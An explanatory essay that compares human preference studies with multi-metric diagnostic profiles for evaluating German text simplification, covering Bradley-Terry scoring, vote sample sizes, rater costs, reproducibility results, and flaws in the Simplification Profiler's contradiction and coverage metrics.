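# Replacing human preference studies with multi-metric diagnostic profiles when evaluating generated text

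## Preference studies and diagnostic profiles as ways to judge text

Text simplification rewrites a text to make it easier to read without changing its meaning. Its audiences include language learners, adults with limited literacy and people with intellectual disabilities. Language models now do much of the rewriting. Developers of these systems change the model, prompt or settings many times, and each time they have to decide whether the new configuration produces better text than the old one.

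In a preference study, people compare or rate outputs and state which they prefer. The result is usually a single preference score, such as the share of comparisons that a configuration won. A diagnostic profile instead reports several metrics separately. Each metric is a rule or model that assigns a number to one property of a text without a person judging it. In January 2026, Klöser, Beele and Kraft proposed profiles as an alternative to preference studies and built the Simplification Profiler, a toolkit for German, to show how that could work. The choice between the two also matters outside text simplification, because developers judge chat assistants and other open-ended writing largely by preference.

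### One sentence, three simplifications

Take a source text of one sentence, from a news item about inflation:

> After inflation had stayed above the two percent target for more than a year, the central bank raised its key interest rate by half a percentage point to make borrowing more expensive and so dampen demand.

Three configurations simplify it.

- Concise: "Prices were rising too fast. So the central bank raised interest rates."
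- Detailed: "Inflation means that prices go up. The central bank wants prices to rise by about two percent a year. For more than a year they rose faster. So the bank raised its main interest rate by half a percentage point. Loans now cost more. People should then spend less, and prices should rise more slowly."
- Faulty: "Prices were rising too fast. So the central bank lowered interest rates."

Suppose a hundred people compare the concise text with the detailed one, and 58 choose the concise one. The developer knows which text more of these people liked, but very little else. The other 42 may have wanted the word "inflation" explained, or they may have wanted the numbers.

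The vote can fail completely on the faulty text. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a German preference study with 15 readers with intellectual disabilities. To keep the task light, they showed the readers two simplifications without the original and asked which one they understood better. In that set-up the faulty text would do about as well as the concise one, because the question was about ease of understanding and the two texts, which differ by a single word, are equally easy to understand.

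A small profile of the same three texts, counted by hand, looks like this:

| Text | Words per sentence | Facts kept, out of 6 | Contradictions of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Detailed | 9.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Faulty | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The table now has separate columns for the error and for the information lost to brevity. A toolkit has to use a model to fill in the last two columns, and the model makes mistakes that a careful hand count would not. The table alone isn't enough to decide whether to ship the concise text or the detailed one, because that depends on who will read it, and the table has no information about readers.

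### The measuring tools

A preference score depends partly on the form of the question. In a pairwise comparison, a rater (anyone who judges outputs in a study) picks the better of two texts. On a rating scale, the rater gives each text a mark, say from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings of the same outputs gave contradictory preferences for about 60 percent of the feedback data.

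Researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model to turn many pairwise votes into one score per configuration. It sets the probability that configuration A beats configuration B at exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are their scores. If A's score is one point higher, A should win about 73 percent of the time.

Metrics can be grouped by the input they need. A reference-based metric compares the output with a human-written simplification, called the reference. SARI, the usual one in this field, checks which word sequences the system added, deleted and kept against those in the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) showed in *LENS* that SARI penalizes a good simplification for using a synonym of the word in the reference, and that BERTScore rated some systems that merely copied or damaged the source above human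 writers.

A reference-free metric does not need such a model answer. Readability formulas are the simplest kind. Gao and colleagues used a German formula that multiplies the percentage of long words by 0.2744 and the average sentence length by 0.2656, adds the two and subtracts 1.693. A text with 20 percent long words and 12 words per sentence scores about 7, on a scale where 4 is very simple and 15 very complex.

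Checking meaning requires a trained model. An NLI (natural language inference) model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the source and the faulty text, it should classify the pair as a contradiction. The detailed text is harder to judge because its opening definition of inflation isn't in the source, so a strict reading would count the definition as unsupported. Gao and colleagues had the same problem when people picked the simplifications for their study, and they allowed additions that were unambiguous.

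An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *CARE* (2026) contains a typical prompt for simplification, in which the judge scores meaning, fluency or simplicity from 0 to 100, with bands from "unusable" to "excellent". Such a judge costs little to run, and a developer can give it new criteria by rewriting the prompt. However, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that LLM judges often miss deliberate damage to a text, grade leniently, and respond to an answer's length and position.

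Three statistics recur wherever researchers compare metrics with people.

- Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT*, compared LLM judges with human experts on German simplifications and got 0.72 for the total score, which means that one set of scores accounts for about half the variation in the other. For simplicity alone r was 0.28, which accounts for less than a tenth.
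- Kendall's tau, in the version this field uses, takes pairs of texts, subtracts the pairs that the metric orders differently from the raters from those it orders the same way, and divides by the total. The metric of Maddela and colleagues reached 0.331, so it put about two pairs in three in the raters' order. A coin would manage one in two. These were also the easier pairs, since the researchers kept only those on which all raters agreed about the order and the scores differed by more than five points out of 100.
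- Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree with one another: 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The three experts of Korobeynikova and colleagues reached 0.75 on the total score but only 0.37 on simplicity. Among the readers with intellectual disabilities in the study by Gao and colleagues, alpha lay between −0.02 and 0.02.

### The case for profiles

Klöser, Beele and Kraft start from the shortage of human ratings. Researchers usually justify a metric by showing that it correlates with such ratings, but most languages have hardly any. Hilasaca, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) write in *Align and Shine* that large, good datasets for training and testing simplification are still scarce outside English. Maddela and colleagues trained their English metric on 12,000 ratings of 2,400 simplifications. The German test set of Korobeynikova and colleagues, to their knowledge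 the largest with human ratings, has only 360 simplifications and three volunteer graders. The Profiler needs no ratings because it uses a discrimination test, which checks whether a classifier can identify from the metrics alone which configuration produced a text.

Their next complaint is that existing ratings embody a single standard of good simplification that nobody wrote down. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, point out that earlier English datasets often left raters to decide for themselves what "simplicity" meant, and that the datasets' creators did not report the raters' educational background. Maddela and colleagues used university students, who gave one overall mark. The problem also occurs outside simplification. According to Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Reddit users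 favour informality and jokes, while the annotators behind two other preference datasets mark them down, so a model tuned to either group's votes learns that group's taste.

It would help to know how far experts' taste differs from that of the people a text is written for. Gao and colleagues trained models on the choices of four simplification experts and tested them on the choices of target readers with intellectual disabilities. The models matched the readers about half the time, which is chance. Models trained on the readers' own choices hardly did better (44 to 52 percent), and even the four most consistent readers often reversed their choice when they saw the same pair again. The experts may well have different tastes, but this experiment can't show it, because the readers' choices may have held too little signal for any model to predict.

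The last reason is that a developer cannot learn from a low score what to repair. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers for overall marks and another to flag ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the overall mark most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. A configuration that produces the faulty text about interest rates could therefore lose very little in a preference score, and its developer would have no hint of where to look.

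This is a good argument against single numbers but a weaker one against asking people, who can answer more than one question. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports human evaluations of chat models along five dimensions, which already amount to a profile of sorts. Grok 3, for example, ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style.

### Replacing people or postponing them

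Klöser, Beele and Kraft's paper is unclear about how much they want profiles to replace. In the abstract, they offer profiles as an alternative to correlating metrics with human preferences. In the conclusion, they offer them as an alternative to preference studies in general, which they call costly and often inflexible. Yet in the limitations section, they write that the Profiler does not substitute for people's overall judgment of quality. They explain that it is meant for the phase of development before a human evaluation, and that relating profiles to the judgments of specific user groups is a crucial later step. A developer who read only the conclusion might therefore cancel a human study that, according to the limitations section, should only come later.

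These two claims need different evidence. The replacement claim is that a developer with a good profile can do without people's judgments. For that to hold, each metric must be valid, meaning it measures the quality it is named for. The metrics must also cover everything that matters to readers, and somebody must decide how much each one counts. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, compared language models on many measures of trustworthiness and tried discarding only the models that a rival matched or beat on every measure. This never removed more than half the candidates. To narrow them to one, Steinle had to add users' preferences about which measures matter, and those have to come from people.

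The more modest postponement claim is that a profile is enough to guide development while a system is changing every week, and that people can judge the few versions that remain. For this purpose, the metrics have to respond to changes in the writing and detect gross faults, but they can be somewhat wrong because a later study will correct them. However, the later study can't correct the mistake if a bad metric eliminates a good configuration early on, because no reader ever sees that configuration.

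The same finding can affect the replacement and postponement claims very differently. If a coverage metric correlated only weakly with what target readers say they missed, the replacement claim would fail for that audience, but a developer who was only postponing the study could still use the metric with some care. The discrimination test is relevant mostly to postponement. It can show that the metrics respond to a new prompt, but not that the prompt improved the text, since a classifier could recognise a configuration as easily by its mistakes as by its merits. Low agreement among raters is harder to interpret. It makes a preference study look like a poor standard, but it also leaves defenders of replacement without reliable human judgments to check the metrics against.

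### Other answers to the same problem

Some researchers prefer to train one metric to reproduce human ratings. Maddela and colleagues did this first for text simplification, and their metric's tau of 0.331 was more than double SARI's 0.149. *REFeREE* (Huang and Kochmar, 2024) removed the need for human-written references, and Korobeynikova and colleagues built a German version from the scores of LLM judges. These metrics give developers a score in seconds, and that score reflects whatever standard the raters or judges had in mind.

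Liu and colleagues go further and question whether separate scores are worth having. They had seven LLM judges mark simplifications and found that the judges agreed more on one overall mark (0.657, where 1 is the maximum) than on separate marks for meaning (0.650) and simplicity (0.640). However, the judges agreed even more on separate marks for fluency (0.672). These differences seem too small to settle the question, and agreement among judges doesn't show that their marks are correct.

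Others want to keep the human study and repair it. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) still calls human evaluation the gold standard for simplification, but acknowledges that what counts as simple varies with the audience. Clearer instructions seem to help. Three experts working for Liu and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.671, though on only 80 simplifications, compared with 0.228 in an older English dataset. Säuberli et al. changed what the study measured. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, they had people with and without intellectual disabilities read German texts on a tablet, and tried multiple-choice comprehension questions and response times alongside difficulty ratings. A question about whether loans had become more expensive would expose the faulty text, provided that someone had written the answer key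 from the source.

An evaluation can also use metrics for some judgments and human preferences for others. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes an interface for exploring votes from LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. The paper suggests that users pick a different measure for each type of prompt, such as correctness for mathematics, where votes alone cannot capture what matters. In the inflation example, an NLI model would reject the text with the lowered interest rate, and readers would choose between the other two.

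## Running a human preference study and what it costs

Suppose the developer from the inflation example now has two configurations to compare, one that writes concisely and one that explains everything. To find out which one readers prefer, the developer needs a sample of source texts rather than a single news item, people to vote on the outputs, and enough votes to tell a real preference from luck.

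### Collecting the votes

The source texts should resemble those the system will meet in use, because the mix can change which system wins. *Who Defines "Best"?* analyses 135,634 votes that visitors to LMArena cast between April and July 2025. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Similarly, a configuration that wins on news items might lose on letters from a housing office. Some source texts also lead to outputs that barely differ. More than 1,000 of the LMArena prompts were bare greetings, and visitors still picked a winner for 79 percent of them, presumably largely at random. A source text that is already simple would attract the same sort of vote.

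Many studies then recruit very few raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 conference papers in which people judged longer generated texts, and found that the most common number of raters was three. Among the papers that described their raters, half used experts in the subject, 31 percent used students and 13 percent used the papers' own authors. Few of these people are likely to need simplified text. Crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific, which pay members of the public for short online tasks, can supply far more raters, but most of them aren't the target readers either.

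Each rater sees a source text with two simplifications. The developer hides which configuration produced each one and randomizes their order, so that neither a model's reputation nor its place on the screen can bias the vote. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, adds a useful step. Raters first choose A, B, "both good" or "both bad", and the software locks that vote before showing them questions about six separate qualities. This prevents them from changing their overall choice to fit the reasons they give later.

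Asking raters to explain their preferences needn't add much time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed raters who compared two long answers based on a document. They took 419 seconds on average when they only chose an answer, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons.

Most studies also need a check that raters are reading the texts. Hosking and colleagues included pairs in which one text answered a different request, and raters scored that text lower more than 97 percent of the time. In a simplification study, the developer could include a simplified version of a different article.

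### Turning votes into a score

Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry fraction by exp(θA), where θ is a configuration's score, shows that only the gap between the two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

Solving this for the gap gives θA − θB = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is A's win rate. A win rate of 55 percent means a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. At 52 percent the gap is 0.08. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so researchers usually fix one configuration's score at zero.

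With more than two configurations, software finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. For example, raters in *ReproHum* (Arvan and Parde, 2025) compared four systems that paraphrase questions, choosing the paraphrase closer in meaning to the original, with 600 votes for each pair of systems. Out of 1,800 votes each, the systems won 1,413, 913, 779 and 495. Because every pair had the same number of votes, these totals are enough to fit the model. With the last system's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.77, 0.79, 0.54 and 0, and the first system's predicted win rate against the second is 73 percent.

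(The winner in that study was also the system that changed the wording least. A paraphraser that copied its input would keep the meaning perfectly, so a developer who asks raters only about meaning should expect timid configurations to do well.)

The model assumes that all configurations can be placed on a single scale. If A beats B 55 percent of the time and B beats C by the same margin, A has to beat C about 60 percent of the time. But readers might prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its examples, and C to A for its tone, and the fit would average this cycle away.

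A score also needs a margin of error. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* resamples the votes at random 500 times, refits the model each time and takes the range that contains 95 percent of the results. It ranks one system above another only if the first system's range lies entirely above the second's.

### How many votes are enough

In the first example, 58 of 100 people chose the concise text. If readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 13 percent of the time, so the developer can't conclude much from the result.

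To plan a study, the developer has to choose two error rates. The usual choices are a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (in either direction) and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a true win rate p, the number of independent votes is then

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.55 this comes to 783. For p = 0.52 it is about 4,900. The margin over 50 percent sits in the denominator and the formula squares it, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of votes. Raising the power to 90 percent raises the first figure to about 1,050, according to Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*

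These are minimum figures. They leave out ties, which made up 27.5 percent of the LMArena votes if "both bad" counts as a tie. At that rate, getting 783 decisive votes takes about 1,080 votes in total. The figures also assume that votes are independent. If ten people vote on each source text and their votes on it have a correlation of 0.1, the number of decisive votes needed nearly doubles, from 783 to about 1,490. Lee found almost no such effect on LMArena, but few visitors there enter the same prompt. A simplification study with 80 source texts and ten votes on each is much more likely to be affected.

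Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before committing money. In Lee's example, a configuration wins 56 percent of 50 pilot votes, which implies that about 731 votes are needed. But with only 50 votes, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 70 percent, so the study could need 66 votes or many thousands. A pilot this small can reveal little beyond a very large difference. It seems safer to decide in advance what margin would be worth acting on and calculate the number of votes from that.

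Lee found margins this small, with the winner taking 60 percent or less, in six of 34 pairs of chat models that had at least 200 decisive votes per pair. Successive versions of one simplifier may differ by a single line of the prompt, so they are probably closer to each other than two unrelated chat models are.

For a developer who can't afford the votes, Lee recommends a fixed, curated set of prompts, which should show differences more clearly. The evidence for this is mixed. Win rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a curated set of chat tasks, than on LMArena, but the median margin was smaller (28.5 points above 50 percent, compared with 32.1) and a slightly larger share of model pairs were near-ties. MT-Bench supplied only 15 pairs, so its median margin and share of near-ties are both uncertain.

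None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read used a power calculation to set its sample size, and the median study had 170 judged samples. With 170 independent votes, a study would detect a true 55 percent preference only about a quarter of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is therefore weak evidence that the two systems are equally good.

### The price

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying raters at least $12 an hour and sets an absolute minimum of $8. Prolific also charges a fee, which is about 43 percent of rater pay for companies and about 33 percent for universities and non-profits. At the recommended rate, a company spends about $17 per hour of rating, so the total cost depends mostly on how long each comparison takes.

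| Time per comparison | 783 votes | 4,900 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | $56 | $350 |
| 1 minute | $224 | $1,400 |
| 7 minutes | $1,560 | $9,780 |

The first row uses the time Arvan and Parde allowed for pairs of short questions, and the last uses the 419 seconds CH-Wang and colleagues measured for long answers. The one-minute figure for a paragraph with two simplifications is a guess.

Careless raters raise these costs. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the answers of 23. That raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, more than the $68.75 that local students would have cost. Low pay may also narrow the range of people who take part. Prolific cites research suggesting that half-hour studies need to offer its members about $16 an hour to avoid this.

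Expert judgments cost much more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,070 judgments of legal writing from practising lawyers and valued their time at $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment, though much of the work was unpaid.

Klöser, Beele and Kraft call preference studies costly, and they are clearly right when the raters are lawyers or the documents are long. The claim is less convincing for short simplifications rated by ordinary crowd workers, since a $224 study costs little compared with a developer's salary. Repetition is a bigger problem, because testing twenty successive versions this way costs about $4,500 and means waiting for votes twenty times. If none of the versions made any difference, the developer should expect about one false positive at the 5 percent level.

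When the judges must be target readers, the number of available readers may limit a study more than money does. The study by Gao and colleagues had 15 readers, so each would have to judge about 52 pairs to reach 783 votes, and those votes would be far from independent.

### What an overall vote adds

A rater who picks the better of two texts judges them as a whole, including qualities nobody thought to list. Someone might reject the detailed text about interest rates because "Inflation means that prices go up" sounds condescending. A profile without a metric for condescension would miss that, and its developer might never learn the metric was needed. Each rater also makes their own trade-off between brevity and completeness, so nobody has to assign weights to the two.

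Yang and colleagues offer the best recent evidence that the method of judging matters. They prompted a language model to produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 realistic legal tasks. Lawyers then judged the results by comparing pairs and by scoring each text against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The ranking from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring.

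This result is awkward for profiles, because a rubric is close to a profile that people fill in by hand, but it is less damaging than it first looks. The gap was much smaller on individual judgments, with comparisons favouring the intended winner 67 percent of the time and rubric scores 54 percent. The rubric points were also summed, a step that a profile deliberately avoids. The "correct" order came from the prompts, which one experienced lawyer had judged to produce realistic differences. Still, the 0.150 should worry anyone who hopes to replace preference votes with a weighted sum of metrics.

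### What distorts the votes

The small effect of factual errors on overall marks already suggested that raters don't weigh all qualities equally well. In a second experiment, also from 2023, Hosking and colleagues looked at why raters miss such errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language, and collected judgments on 1,500 outputs. To estimate the true error rates, they themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive.

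The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the finding is about readers, and there is no obvious reason why readers would have changed. Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive. If fluent readers tend to rate complex language higher, they may mark simplified text down for being simpler. However, these raters weren't judging simplifications, and clear instructions to raters might remove much of the effect.

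Asking about each quality separately does not fully solve this. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to the wrong request, the raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. Since the request doesn't affect whether a statement is true, a bad first impression had apparently influenced the other ratings.

*Who Defines "Best"?* shows that style affects votes even when an answer is simply right or wrong. It analyzes 2,143 LMArena votes on mathematics questions with a definite answer, where two language models agreed on which responses were correct. In 23 percent of cases, one response was right and the other wrong, and visitors chose the right one 74 percent of the time. They did worst on fiddly calculations, such as discounts and taxes. In another 67 percent, both responses were right, and visitors still picked a winner in 56 percent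 of those.

Choosing between two correct answers by how well they are explained is sensible, and a developer would want to know about that preference. Failing to choose the correct answer in a quarter of the cases where only one was correct is a fault. Neither style won consistently. About half of the winning responses were labelled concise and about half elaborate, with some labelled both. A language model assigned these labels, so they are only a rough guide.

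### Whether a second study would agree

If a preference study measures something real, a second team that repeats it should get a similar result. ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which teams repeat published evaluations, tested this. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new attempts to repeat six experiments. It measures the difference between original and repeat scores with CV*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. Zero means identical scores, anything up to about 10 is good, and above 30 is poor.

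| What raters judged | How they answered | Raters in the repeat | CV* | System pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | Best and worst of four | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases | Better of two | 120, in each of two repeats | 4.11 | 6 of 6, both times |
| Readability of questions and answers | 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning kept after a change of tone | 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
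| Overall quality of summaries | Better of two | 4, in each of two repeats | 33.89 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual truth of definitions | Yes or no | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

Only the summary experiment with four raters asked for an overall preference, and its result reversed in one of the two repeats. The two systems were close in all three studies, and each had only about 30 items, which the sample-size formula would have shown was too few to compare them reliably.

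Arvan and Parde successfully repeated the paraphrase study on a different crowdsourcing platform, with different pay and entry requirements, and got the same order for all four systems. Their raters agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.539, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), but 600 votes per pair were enough to reproduce the order.

*ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, did not reproduce the original study's ranking. Six raters used a slider to score how well six systems had kept the meaning of 50 sentences while making them more positive. The system that had come first in the original study, with about 90 out of 100, came last with 46. Agreement among the new raters was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.103.

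The original team used professional raters and held a practice session where the raters could ask questions. Onderková and colleagues recruited crowdworkers and couldn't hold a practice session, which they suspect made the difference. This is plausible, because "keep the meaning but make it more positive" is confusing to judge. But the original study did not report how well its raters agreed, so its result may have been just as fragile.

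The organizers expected the 2025 round to be the last, and no 2026 round seems to have followed.

### How far better protocols help

Defenders of preference studies can reply that most of these failures come from bad studies, and this reply has considerable merit. Across the ReproNLP rounds from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found a CV* below 23 in 13 of the 14 experiments with seven or more raters. Comparing texts worked somewhat better than rating them one at a time (an average CV* of 16 against 23), and the two worst results came from asking raters to count things. The experiments were few and varied, so they can't isolate the effect of any one design choice, but these patterns are consistent with the sample-size calculation.

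Mei and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the papers they read described any procedure for checking the quality of the ratings, and 9 percent reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. Some researchers may have taken more care than they reported.

Larger samples reduce noise but don't remove a bias that most raters share. Even ten thousand votes wouldn't expose the faulty text about interest rates if the raters never saw the source.

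Training raters can help with bias as well as noise. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on four sets of conversations. The crowdworkers' ratings agreed poorly with the experts' (a median kappa of 0.33) and were consistently too generous. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, several examples and trained raters to partly reduce the spread of first impressions.

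Besides adding to the wages, training changes how raters judge. In a practice session, they learn what the researchers mean by a good text. They then agree more, partly because they apply the researchers' standard instead of their own, and they may stop reacting to qualities the researchers overlooked. Training is worthwhile for checking whether a simplification kept the facts, but it is a poor choice when the developer wants to know which version an untrained reader would prefer.

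## Building a diagnostic profile metric by metric

The developer of a diagnostic profile has to choose beforehand which qualities of a text to measure and find a metric for each one, whereas a human rater can react to any quality. Several common metrics measure something slightly different from what their names suggest.

### Choosing the qualities

*Profiling German Text Simplification with Model-Fingerprints* (Klöser, Beele and Kraft, 2026) divides the qualities of a simplification into two groups. Correct language, factual accuracy and coherence are universal, so every simplification should have them. Difficulty, amount of content, use of terminology and text length depend on context.

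More of a universal quality is always better, but for a context-dependent quality, the developer first has to set a target, such as at most ten words per sentence, and then check how close the texts' scores come to it. In the inflation example, the source has 36 words, the concise text has 12, and the detailed text has 55. The developer can't judge either text's length without first deciding who will read it.

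Even the rules of correct language depend somewhat on the audience. Leichte Sprache, a form of German written for people with intellectual disabilities, among others, splits long compounds with hyphens ("Zentral-Bank"), and an ordinary spelling checker may flag these as errors.

The paper describes nine metrics, which cover the qualities as follows:

| Quality | Metrics in the Profiler | Compares with the source? |
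|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Content correctness | Yes |
| Correct language | Language correctness | No |
| Coherence | Similarity of neighbouring sentences | No |
| Difficulty | Rule-based simplicity, readability, average sentence length | No |
| Amount of content | Content coverage, named entities | Yes |
| Length | Text length | Yes |
| Terminology | None of its own | – |

The closest thing to a terminology metric is a rule against technical terms, which flagged only 3.37 percent of 10,000 five-sentence excerpts from German Wikipedia. That seems very low for an encyclopedia, so the rule probably misses most technical terms.

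The experiments use 23 features, but the paper doesn't list them. The six components of the readability index are obvious candidates for some of the other 14. A developer who wants to repeat the experiments will have to look for the list in the released code.

### Checking for contradictions

Content correctness relies on an NLI model, whose first input is the premise and whose second is the hypothesis. The Profiler uses each source sentence in turn as the premise and the complete simplification as the hypothesis. For a source of n sentences, the score is

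COR = (100 / n) × Σ (1 − P(contradiction))

A score of 100 means the model found no contradiction. The faulty text about interest rates should score close to 0, because it contradicts the only sentence in its source.

With a longer source, averaging makes the same error much harder to see. A simplification that flatly contradicts one of five source sentences and agrees with the other four scores 80. A harmless text would also score 80 if the model gave every source sentence a 20 percent probability of contradiction. Averaging over a whole test set hides the error almost completely. With five-sentence sources, a configuration that reverses a fact in one text out of twenty would score 99.

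The developer can easily fix this by recording the highest contradiction probability in each text and reporting the share of texts where it exceeds a threshold.

The formula also doesn't penalize invented claims. If a simplification adds that the head of the central bank has resigned, and the source doesn't mention a resignation, an NLI model should find neither entailment nor contradiction, so the score stays at 100.

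*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel et al., 2021) uses NLI in a way that would catch this. It pairs each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averages the results. In its main example, the three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average of 0.67 doesn't show where the problem is, but the 0.04 shows which sentence to check. The Profiler tests the simplification as a whole, so it can identify the source sentence involved in a contradiction but not the faulty sentence in the simplification.

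Laban and colleagues also tried eight ways of dividing up the texts, including the Profiler's pairing of one source sentence with a complete output. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, where guessing gives 50 percent. With their better NLI model and no further training, the Profiler's pairing came last at 68.4 percent, against 72.1 percent for sentence pairs. With a weaker NLI model, the gap was much wider (58.7 against 70.3). Pairing two consecutive source sentences with one output sentence did slightly better than sentence pairs, probably because writers often merge two sentences into one. These results are only a rough guide to the Profiler, because its scores come from contradiction and theirs came from entailment.

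This method has a different drawback for simplification, because it counts every unsupported statement as an error, even a true one such as the detailed text's definition of inflation. A profile could report contradictions and unsupported statements separately, so the developer could forbid contradictions and still allow explanations.

The Profiler may catch more unsupported statements in practice than its formula implies. Laban and colleagues' benchmark counts such statements as errors, yet when they trained a version of their checker on contradiction probabilities alone, its accuracy fell only from 74.4 to 72.5 percent. NLI models apparently assign some unsupported statements a raised probability of contradiction.

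Developers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, use SummaC to check whether simplified text keeps its meaning. They note on Wikimedia Phabricator, a task tracker, that the original paper validated SummaC only on English, but they also cite a later study in which it worked well for other widely used languages.

### Measuring what the simplification keeps

Content coverage is supposed to reveal omissions. For each source sentence, the Profiler multiplies two numbers:

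Cov = P(entailment) × similarity

The similarity measures how close the simplification is in meaning to the source sentence. The final score is again an average over the source sentences, multiplied by 100. Klöser and colleagues expect the combination to be more robust than either number alone, since a text scores well only if it does well on both.

As printed, however, the formula tests entailment in the wrong direction. The source sentence is the premise and the complete simplification is the hypothesis, so the model estimates whether this one sentence entails the whole simplification. To find omissions, the model should estimate whether the simplification entails the source sentence.

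In a hypothetical example, the source has five unrelated sentences, similarity is 0.8 throughout, and the NLI model is ideal. One simplification restates all five sentences, and another restates only the first.

| | Restates all five | Restates only the first |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence as premise (as printed) | 0 | 16 |
| Simplification as premise | 80 | 16 |

When entailment is computed in the printed direction, the complete text scores 0 because no single source sentence entails all of it, while the text that dropped four fifths of the content scores higher.

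The released code may not work this way. In the paper's example, a one-sentence source about bad weather and inflation becomes "Because of bad weather, experts predict higher prices." The source clearly entails this sentence, so the entailment part of the printed formula should be close to 1, yet the published chart shows a clear deficit in coverage. Either the similarity score causes the whole deficit or the code swaps the two roles. Coverage was also higher for prompts that asked for content preservation than for prompts that only named a target audience, which is easier to explain if the roles are swapped. Readers should check the code before trusting or dismissing the metric.

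Even with the roles swapped, a strict NLI model would score the concise text near zero, because the text doesn't entail its full 36-word source sentence, although it kept two of six facts in the hand count. A person or a language model would first have to split the source into separate facts, and a language model can drop a fact in that step too.

Klöser and colleagues add two cruder measures. The first is the length of the output relative to the source (0.33 for the concise text and 1.53 for the detailed one). It is hard to get wrong, but it can't distinguish an explanation from padding. The second, the named-entity ratio, uses names of people, places and organizations as a stand-in for key facts. Klöser and colleagues give no formula for it. If it only compares the number of names in the two texts, replacing one bank's name with another's would leave it unchanged, and it would be undefined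 for the inflation source, which contains no names. Laban and colleagues tested a related check that looked for names in a summary that were missing from the source, and it reached a balanced accuracy of only 56.8 percent.

### Measuring the writing

The Profiler uses LanguageTool, an open-source grammar and style checker, to measure language correctness and rule-based simplicity. Spelling and grammar mistakes lower the correctness score. The simplicity rules discourage long sentences, long or abstract words, passives, genitives, negation and subordinate clauses, among other things.

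Both scores use the same formula. R_w is the share of words without a violation, and R_sc is the share of sub-clauses without one:

S = (2 / (1/R_w + 1/R_sc))²

The expression inside the brackets is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is. If 95 percent of words and 80 percent of sub-clauses are free of violations, the harmonic mean is about 0.87, and squaring it gives 0.75.

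Squaring spreads out the scores of nearly perfect texts. The score drops by almost 0.10 when the harmonic mean falls from 1.00 to 0.95, while it drops by less than 0.03 when the mean falls from 0.30 to 0.25. But squaring also makes the score harder to interpret. A text with 87 percent on both ratios also gets about 0.75, although it has more problems with words and fewer with sub-clauses. The developer could report the two ratios instead.

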